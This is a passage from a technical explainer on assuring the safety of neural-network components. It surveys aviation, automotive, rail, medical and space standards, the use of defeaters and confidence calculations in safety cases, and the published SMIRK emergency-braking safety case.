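EASA based its rulemaking on Issue 02, according to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a generic framework for systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. A second proposal will apply the framework to specific areas, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal. The objective numbers above therefore come from guidance that EASA expects to replace, and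 an applicant starting now should use them as a description of the evidence, not as a list of legal duties.

The proposed Issue 03 covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. It also covers systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's summary of the opening chapters in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could reduce the evidence required, but the safety benefit would have to be as well established as the risk. For instance, a claim that an earlier version prevented accidents wouldn't automatically hold for its retrained successor.

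Neither the guidance nor the draft rules specify which tools are acceptable. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

### The unfinished aviation standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to fill that gap and satisfy both European and American authorities, as one jointly written standard already does for ordinary software. The working group missed its June 2026 publication target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's status page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027. One sign of the difficulty is the number of comments on a first ballot in 2025, about 1,800 according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

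As presented in August 2025, the draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. It also goes no higher than DAL C, the third-highest of the five assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not at first accept networks at those levels. They add that a network doesn't get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system, so adding a monitor won't automatically reduce what the applicant must show.

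The cap at DAL C roughly matches what engineers can test. For large aircraft, authorities usually expect failures at that level of severity to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, supporting that rate would take 300,000 failure-free hours, which 35 aircraft flying day and night could collect in a year. Supporting a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours.

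The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different objection to the draft, worrying that it puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. Its own approach is to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The function has DAL D, the level for minor failures. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance for that product.

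The FAA has also listed the characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements for the deployed system. They include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and the network's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain. The list also includes "sensitivity", which the FAA defines as the change in the output when the *input* changes. Parameter sensitivity is missing from this list too, although testing the deployed file would at least reveal the effects of any conversion that had already happened.

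### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents for cars cover different causes of unsafe behavior. Suppose a car drives past a stop sign without stopping. ISO 26262 applies if a memory fault corrupted a weight or a programmer made a mistake in the braking code. ISO 21448 applies if everything worked as designed but the design wasn't good enough, for example because low sun blinded the camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such design weaknesses when they are inside the AI element, for example a training set with too few images of signs against the sun.

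Under ISO 21448, engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. They then try to shrink the two hazardous groups by fixing known dangers and searching for unknown ones. Retraining can move a situation from a safe group to a hazardous one. Version 4.2 of the stop-sign detector might handle signs at night well enough for engineers to classify them as known and safe. In the earlier example, version 4.3 made 150 new mistakes on night images. Until someone tests version 4.3 at night, those signs belong with the unknown dangers, even though the old record still lists them as safe.

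The division can also hide a dependency between the documents. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves random hardware faults to ISO 26262. But retraining the detector can raise the share of memory faults that are dangerous, which makes the hardware team's calculation wrong even though the hardware hasn't changed. The safety case should therefore link the parameter file to that calculation, so that a new file prompts a review of both the AI team's evidence and the hardware calculation.

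#### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

The ISO specification *Road vehicles* (2024) devotes a clause to assurance arguments for AI systems. It covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, how to evaluate the result, and what numerical targets can add to qualitative arguments. A later clause on operation covers periodic re-evaluation of the argument and treats retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment together. A manufacturer therefore can't treat retraining as routine maintenance that doesn't affect the argument.

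The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published a worked example for an object detector, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It uses the stop-sign detector and SR1 to SR3, the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position. Hawkins also led the AMLAS manual, whose process is similar to that of PAS 8800. The documents from each phase, such as the data requirements and verification results, become evidence in the argument.

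Several of the specification's requirements go beyond a list of tests:

- The engineers define the input space twice. One definition describes the outside world, such as weather and types of road, and the other describes the data, such as image size and resolution.
- They link each refined AI safety requirement to something outside it, such as a requirement on the car, a critical scenario or a known cause of poor performance.
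- They report to the vehicle team if the detector fails a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space.
- They identify the differences between the development and target computers and evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements.

The report to the vehicle team is especially useful because the team can design the rest of the car to compensate for the network's weaknesses. If the detector works only up to fog level 0.5, the vehicle team can forbid automated driving in thicker fog. Hawkins also includes a step before the detector to reject images that are too dark, too noisy or taken with a damaged camera. A rejection can put the car into a safe state.

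The example also shows that ambiguous wording can change what a requirement permits. In Hawkins's version, SR2 states that where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, but a supplier could read it as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them. A standard cannot prevent such a misreading, so a person has to check what each requirement permits.

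#### UL 4600 and the United Nations rules

UL 4600 is an American standard that requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product. It has long lists of topics that the case must address, including the training data, behaviour outside the operational design domain, and changes to the product, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. The makers can argue that a topic doesn't apply, but they can't simply omit the mandatory ones. An independent assessor checks the case. The makers also define indicators, such as the rate at which a detector loses track of signs, and use them after release to check whether the claims still hold. The standard sets no minimum level of safety, so a case for a poor detector could meet its structural requirements if the assessor accepted a low target.

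Vehicle approval, by contrast, is a legal requirement. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver. Its safety annex requires the manufacturer to document how the system works, analyse its hazards and show the approval authority that it is free of unreasonable risk. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, would explicitly require a safety case and an audited safety management system. Neither regulation specifies how many road signs a network may miss, so the manufacturer has to derive and defend such figures.

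### Other industries

IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL scheme, predates the current use of neural networks. Its 2010 edition advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above. That entry concerns programs that use AI to work around faults while the system runs, so it doesn't settle whether a frozen network may detect a hand, though engineers sometimes quote it as a ban on AI. The more serious obstacle is that the standard calls for engineers to specify, review and trace software in ways that don't work for learned weights. It also requires an impact analysis before any modification, and for retraining, engineers usually conclude that everything may have changed.

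ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI systems by their technology and by how they are used. Class I systems can meet existing functional safety standards in full. Class II systems can't, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For Class III systems, no such methods are known. Usage level A1 applies to a network that makes decisions within a safety function. Level C applies to a network outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D to one that can't affect it at all.

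The cutting machine shows why the second grading matters. If the hand detector alone stops the blade, it is at level A1 and the makers need all the evidence they can get. If a light curtain stops the blade and the network only flashes a warning lamp, the network is at level C. It isn't at level D because a worse network would lead operators to trip the curtain more often, which places more demands on it. TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them but was still a draft in 2025.

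Rail, medicine and space have each added AI to an existing system of assurance:

| Industry | Main documents | What the makers have to produce | When the network changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail signalling | EN 50129 for the safety case, EN 50716 for software | A safety case that an independent assessor reviews | An impact analysis and an updated safety case |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 for risk, IEC 62304 for software | A risk management file and records of the software's development | A new risk assessment; in the United States, a plan approved in advance can cover some updates |
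| Space | The European space standards (ECSS), with a 2024 handbook on machine learning | Evidence agreed with the customer for the mission | Normal change control; the handbook offers advice, not requirements |

Rail has the strongest tradition of safety cases of the three sectors, but EN 50129 wasn't written for neural networks. Medical device manufacturers have more experience with approved updates, but their standards focus on risk management and don't require a single structured argument.

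### Process or argument

EASA's objectives and the ED-324 draft are mainly process-based. They list activities, and the applicant shows that each was done well. UL 4600 is mainly argument-based, so the maker has to explain why the evidence supports a claim of safety. ISO/PAS 8800 requires both specific activities and an argument that uses their results.

A list of required activities makes omissions easier to find. Suppose the makers of the stop-sign detector never tested it on images from outside its operational design domain. An auditor checking compliance with LM-13 would find no results for that item. A free-form safety case might never mention such tests, and a well-written argument could distract the reader from their absence. UL 4600 includes long lists of topics for this reason.

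Safety arguments are better than prescribed objectives at exposing evidence that is genuine but irrelevant. An applicant might complete every training record, test the trained model thoroughly and then rely on those tests for a converted network that behaves differently at night. EASA anticipated this mistake and included implementation objectives to catch it. A reviewer of a safety argument can also catch unanticipated mistakes, by checking whether the evidence for each claim covers the same parameters, conditions and hazard as the claim itself. This depends on the reviewer's skill and on the applicant having written the claim down.

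Version 4.3 of the detector has 200 negative flips, 150 of them at night. Under Issue 02, the tests across pairs of conditions should reveal the problem at night, provided the makers listed light level as an ODD parameter. The other 50 flips could pass unnoticed, since none of the learning objectives requires a comparison with the previous version. In an argument-based case, all 200 would count directly against any claim that the new version is no worse than the old. But if the makers argued only that the detector exceeds 95%, the argument would be complete without mentioning the flips.

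Neither approach has yet proved better for networks in practice. Civil aviation achieved its very low accident rate mostly with process-based standards, but those standards governed software that engineers could read. The FAA prefers to measure the finished product, which avoids some weaknesses of both approaches but is subject to the limits of testing. Engineers can easily combine the two approaches by using EASA's objectives to check a safety case for missing claims, and using the safety case to explain why each activity's result is good enough.

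All of these documents give the applicant the most discretion over what counts as good enough. Some fixed numbers exist, such as the SIL failure ranges and ISO 26262's hardware target, but they apply to whole safety functions or to random hardware faults. For the network itself, EASA has the applicant define the acceptable levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness, and the tolerance for conversion. In the BSI example, the car maker derives the permitted number of missed stop signs from its own analysis.

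It makes sense to let applicants set their own limits, because a missed hand near a blade and a poor altitude recommendation don't deserve the same one. A universal accuracy figure would be too strict for some networks and far too lax for others. But an applicant who sets the limit after seeing the results can always pass. EASA's guidance partly guards against this by placing the acceptable levels in the planning documents and requiring that the disturbances used to test stability be representative of the ODD. For parameter changes, no standard described here sets numerical limits on conversion error, dangerous bit flips or negative flips, but the stop-sign team could likewise fix its own before it trains version 4.3.

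## Judging whether a safety case is good enough

The stop-sign team could set limits in advance, meet all of them and still release an unsafe detector, because the limits were wrong or the evidence was about a different network. Someone who didn't write the safety case therefore has to read the finished version and look for where it fails.

### What a reviewer checks

SCSC distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. Suppose the makers argue that detector 4.2 misses at most one sign in 200 because it found all 598 signs in a test. They add the premises that the signs were a random sample of those the cars will meet and that the test used the detector the cars run. The conclusion then follows with 95% confidence. If the team photographed all 598 signs in one town in June, the argument is still valid but not sound,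 because the signs weren't a random sample of those the cars will meet.

A reviewer tests an inference by asking whether the claim could be false even if all its sub-claims were true, and tests evidence by asking whether it is relevant and trustworthy. SCSC expect authors to justify any difference between the test conditions and those in the claim. They also expect competent people to have produced the evidence and kept it under version control, so that others can check it. The reviewer asks who checked each assumption, such as that the lens is clean, and how anyone would notice if it stopped being true.

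When a result counts against a safety case, SCSC also want authors to change the argument or weaken the claim, and never to leave the result out. For instance, the makers of version 4.3 might limit the claim to daylight because of the 150 new mistakes it made at night.

Claims that a team writes before it has any evidence need particular care. SCSC warns that these can become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the team then designs tests to confirm them. It helps to ask the team which test result would have made it give up the claim.

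### Working through a defeater

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Take the claim "the deployed network is the one that was tested". The evidence is a start-up log, in which the fingerprint of the car's parameter file matches the expected one. A reviewer might record four defeaters:

| Defeater | What it puts in doubt | What would answer it |
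|---|---|---|
| The packing script calculates the expected fingerprint from whatever file it packs, so the check compares the file with itself | The evidence | Take the expected fingerprint from the test report, then load a wrong file and confirm that the car rejects it |
| The engineers ran the fog tests before they converted the network | The claim | Repeat the tests on the deployed file |
| The car has a newer software library that rounds differently | The inference from "same file" to "same network" | Name the library, compiler and processor in the claim, and check their versions too |
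| A memory fault changes a weight an hour after start-up | The claim, later in the drive | Repeat the check while the car is moving |

The library defeater is realistic, since Shin's 8-bit file produced different outputs on different processors. Paterson and colleagues ask for evidence that a newer library is compatible with the old one, and they apply their deployment checks to every update as well as the first release.

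An answer to a defeater can have defeaters of its own. For example, if the car rejected the wrong file because of its length, the trial didn't test the fingerprint check. The engineers should use a file that differs from the right one in a single weight.

Reviewers cannot pursue every doubt about a safety case indefinitely. For example, two different files could share a fingerprint, but if the fingerprint is 256 bits long, the chance is about one in 10⁷⁷ for any given pair. A reviewer can accept that doubt and record why.

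### Three ways to express confidence

Engineers disagree about how to state the confidence that remains after such a review.

**Assurance 2.0**, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020, requires an indefeasible argument, meaning one with no remaining doubt that could credibly change the decision. The people writing the case must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a small residual risk. As far as possible, the sub-claims must together prove the claim above them. Evidence is weighed by how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. The clean test on 200 signs described earlier, for example, is weak support because a detector that misses one sign in 200 is less than three times as likely to produce that result as one that misses one in 100.

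Nobody can prove they have thought of every doubt about a safety case. For a network that processes road images, the possibility of a kind of image that nobody considered is always a credible defeater, and engineers can answer it only with statistics or a safeguard outside the network.

**Bayesian networks** have nothing to do with neural networks. They are diagrams in which each statement has a probability that depends on the statements feeding into it. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that their test images are representative. If the images are representative, a passed test makes them 99% sure of the claim, and otherwise only 60% sure. Their overall confidence is

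0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 95.1%

If they lower the 90% to 50% after learning that the supplier has changed the camera, the result falls to 79.5%. The diagram also includes doubts that several claims share, which simple multiplication leaves out. But all three inputs are judgements, and few engineers could explain why they chose 60% rather than 40%.

**Subjective logic** divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

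belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With two observations for and two against a claim, belief, disbelief and uncertainty are each one third. With 200 for and 200 against, belief and disbelief are nearly one half each and uncertainty is 0.5%. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, so it would not show whether the evidence is scarce or plentiful but mixed.

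### Updating an opinion from run-time data

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses such opinions to keep a safety case current after release. Its example is a network that finds traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas turn these counts into an opinion on the claim about the network's performance, with 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may have faults that don't show up in the counts.

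In operation, a monitor updates the opinion every ten frames:

1. It counts a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance.
2. It turns the ten results into an opinion. One violation gives a belief of 75%, a disbelief of 8.3% and an uncertainty of 16.7%.
3. It adds this evidence to the evidence behind the claim, which reduces the claim's uncertainty.
4. It then applies a penalty, moving part of the claim's belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from step 2.

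If the penalty takes exactly that proportion and the uncertainty added by hand is left out, one violation in ten frames lowers the belief in the claim from 95.6% to 87.6%. Ten violations in ten frames lower it to 16%. Adding nine good frames and one violation to the old counts would have lowered the belief by about 0.02 percentage points. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from ordinary probability because they want a violation to prompt action quickly and a good record to build confidence slowly.

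The method was tested in a driving simulator, where the monitor has access to the true position of every cone. In one scene, several cones partly hid each other and the network missed them. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it supplied few frames. On a real road, the monitor would need some other way to detect which cones the network had missed.

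Herd and Heinemann suggest that a fleet operator could call in human supervisors when disbelief passes a threshold. To avoid switching back and forth, the operator could wait until the change had lasted for a minimum number of observations.

### When the numbers mislead

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Proponents had usually supported their method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

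The cone detector is a good subject for the same treatment. Three small alterations to the example give strange results:

- Suppose the claim requires a recall of 99%. With 106 misses in 2,440 cones, it is almost certainly false. The formulas still give a belief of 95.6%, because they treat the share of cones found as the belief that the claim is true.
- Suppose the network starts missing 40% of the cones in every frame. No frame reaches the threshold of one half, so every frame counts as a success. After 10,000 such frames, belief has *risen* to 99.1%.
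- Suppose one frame in 1,000 is a violation, year after year. Each penalty removes 8.3% of all the belief accumulated so far, while the good frames in between add less and less to a growing record. After a million frames, belief is about 1%, although 99.9% of the frames passed.

A better threshold would fix the 40% case, and giving less weight to old evidence would help with the long record. Herd and Heinemann list rules for such discounting as future work. They also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, which is rarely true of video.

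Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism of confidence calculations and respond by changing the order of work. Reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and calculate probabilities only if it is, so a high number can no longer obscure a missing premise. Numbers can also serve the more modest purpose of guiding development. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) suggest using estimates of uncertainty to choose between designs or decide which tests to add. Such estimates can be rough, but they have to move in the right direction, unlike the belief in the cone detector, which did not fall when the network got worse.

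### SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians

Complete safety cases for neural networks are rarely public. Sivakumar (2024) points out in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* that publishing one may reveal a design to competitors or attackers, and that writing one takes a large team a long time. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents.

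SMIRK is an exception. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the full safety case for this emergency braking system, and they have released its code and 185 gigabytes of data. The system exists only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should install it in a real car.

When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network of about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, the anomaly filter, compresses that part of the image and rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike the training images, so the system ignores it. If the reconstruction is good, the car brakes at full power.

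#### Requirements and data

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. They judged needless braking harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system missed but can't undo an emergency stop.

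Several of the numerical requirements came from earlier publications. The minimum accuracy of 93%, for instance, came from an example in the AMLAS manual, and the team then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. This check shows that the target is feasible, but not that the remaining risk is tolerable. A reviewer would want a calculation that starts from an acceptable number of collisions, as in the stop-sign example.

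The reviewers inspected the requirements and the data specification separately before comparing notes. Borg and colleagues used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems the reviewers had missed. If one reviewer finds 10 problems, another finds 8, and 4 problems are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. Together they have found 14 different problems, so about 6 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

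The data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so the team put different figures in each dataset. The training data contained two men and a woman, and the final verification data contained another woman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification.

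#### Results

These are the results on the verification images. The limits are those in the written requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

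Neither version meets all four limits. The network alone produces too many false detections, and with the filter it fails the five-frame requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report that the system meets every requirement, because their results table gives the five-frame limit as 3%. There may be a good reason for the looser limit, but the safety case needs to include it.

The filter also causes misses unevenly, which the average miss rate of 3.2% doesn't show. It removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of those misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker, whose clothes presumably looked unlike anything in the training images. Once the running system rejects an object, it ignores it from then on, so a wrong rejection in a single frame can cancel the braking for that person altogether.

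The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. The other two still counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. In one of these, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. SMIRK also passed 25 slightly altered versions of the scenarios, and it never braked for a simple shape.

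The other collision needs an explanation. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres away, who was running towards it at about 3 metres per second. Braking immediately at 8 metres per second squared would have slowed the car to about 3.4 metres per second before impact, but in the simulation it was still travelling at 15.99. Either the brakes took effect late or something in the simulation went wrong, and the recorded braking delay of zero isn't enough to tell which.

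#### What remained open

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has been exposed to hardly any other objects that might resemble a pedestrian. They say it is an open question how to specify enough such examples. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The anomaly filter is unreliable within 10 metres, so the system switches it off there. The team has not systematically analysed which parts of the case would apply to a real car.

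The industrial partners were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. This weakens the case by SCSC's standard for trustworthy evidence, because an assessor needs to know who produced a result and whether they were competent to produce it.

The results come from a single trained network. Training with another seed could produce a network that responds differently to the construction worker, and the published tests don't show how much the result would vary.

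SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and no regulator has accepted it. The *Software Quality Journal* published its safety case under the same title after peer review (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023). Peer reviewers judge whether work is worth publishing but, unlike a licensing authority, don't take responsibility for a product.

### A satellite, a treatment adviser and a train

Hawkins and colleagues built a full AMLAS case for the wildfire-detection satellite mentioned earlier. According to Paterson and colleagues, the argument centres on controlling two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, at every stage of development. The limit on false alarms is a weak point because it comes from the performance of an existing service. Matching that service shows that the satellite is no worse, but not that fire crews can tolerate that many wasted trips. The target of finding 95% of fires is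 also limited to fires the instrument captures. Hawkins led the development of AMLAS, so the case isn't an independent trial of the method. Paterson and colleagues don't mention any regulator or outside assessor accepting the case.

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is outside AMLAS's main scope. Festor and colleagues argued that it avoids specific dangerous treatment decisions. Paterson and colleagues report that defining those decisions was the hardest part, because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain, and that doctors, developers and safety engineers had to define them together. In three of four scenarios, tested on records of past patients, the system recommended fewer hazardous treatments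 than the doctors had given. Festor and colleagues then produced a safer version by penalising unsafe doses during training.

Past records are weak evidence for this claim because they can't show what would have happened to a patient if the doctor had followed the system's advice. The retrained version also needs its own evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe the work as a research use of AMLAS and do not mention approval by a medical regulator.

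The driverless-train detector has to recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through and people close enough for the train's suction to pull them in, without causing needless emergency braking. Thomas and Conrad describe the argument developed by the German project safe.trAIn, which has five parts: a development process adapted to perception, unconventional backup arrangements, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

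Its least settled element is the target. The project accepts failure on 1% of the occasions when the system has to act. The requirement in another analysis was as high as SIL 3 in exceptional cases, which means at most one failure in 1,000 on the scale for rarely used functions. Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about 300 independent obstacles to demonstrate the first target and at least 3,000 to demonstrate the second.

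Comparison with human drivers hasn't settled how demanding the target should be. Thomas and Conrad cite an assumed rate of one driver error in 1,000 hours, which would make the target very demanding. They also cite a study of railway accidents in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. An argument based on that study would justify a much easier target, but the authorities and the public would have to accept the argument. The debate Thomas and Conrad describe is still in progress, so authorities have no finished case to accept or reject.

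### Objections to safety cases as such

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is among the critics who object to the whole approach. She has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. The five-frame requirement in SMIRK shows how easily a favourable reading can go unchallenged, even with separate verifiers.

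The usual answer to this objection is to have reviewers attack the case by looking for defeaters. SCSC also want the planned tests to be broad enough to find counter-evidence. Neither measure helps much if the reviewers work for the case's authors or if nobody has time to follow up on the findings.

A second criticism is that paperwork can replace analysis. The standard example is Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod accident. The contractor preparing the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the case became a formality. One proposed remedy was to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would argue about the dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence and others considered this idea and rejected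 it.

Feakins and colleagues attribute such failures to writing the case after the important decisions have been made. They compare a network to an aircraft engine, whose safety depends on engineers' choices throughout its development as well as on passing its tests. They also argue that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start, in response to critics who would prefer developers to spend their time collecting evidence. SCSC similarly wants the case to inform decisions to deploy, change or retire a system. A reviewer can check whether the case informed decisions by asking for one design decision that changed because of it.

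The hardest criticism to answer is that nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical proof that they do in the six industries they reviewed. SCSC point to a NASA report that sets out evidence for and against seven claimed benefits, drawing on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Interviews can show that engineers find safety cases useful, but not how many accidents would have happened without them.

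Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. If an industry has one serious accident every ten years on average, it has a 37% chance of ten accident-free years even if safety cases change nothing. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are changing many other things.

An engineer who doesn't want to write a safety argument can normally follow an accepted set of rules instead, as makers of conventional aircraft software do. Thomas and Conrad report that no universally accepted rules yet exist for safety-critical machine learning, on the railways or in any other industry. Defenders of safety cases can therefore reply that, until such rules exist, makers of neural-network components have to explain in some form why their evidence is enough, and that a reviewer can challenge a written explanation more easily than an unwritten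 one.
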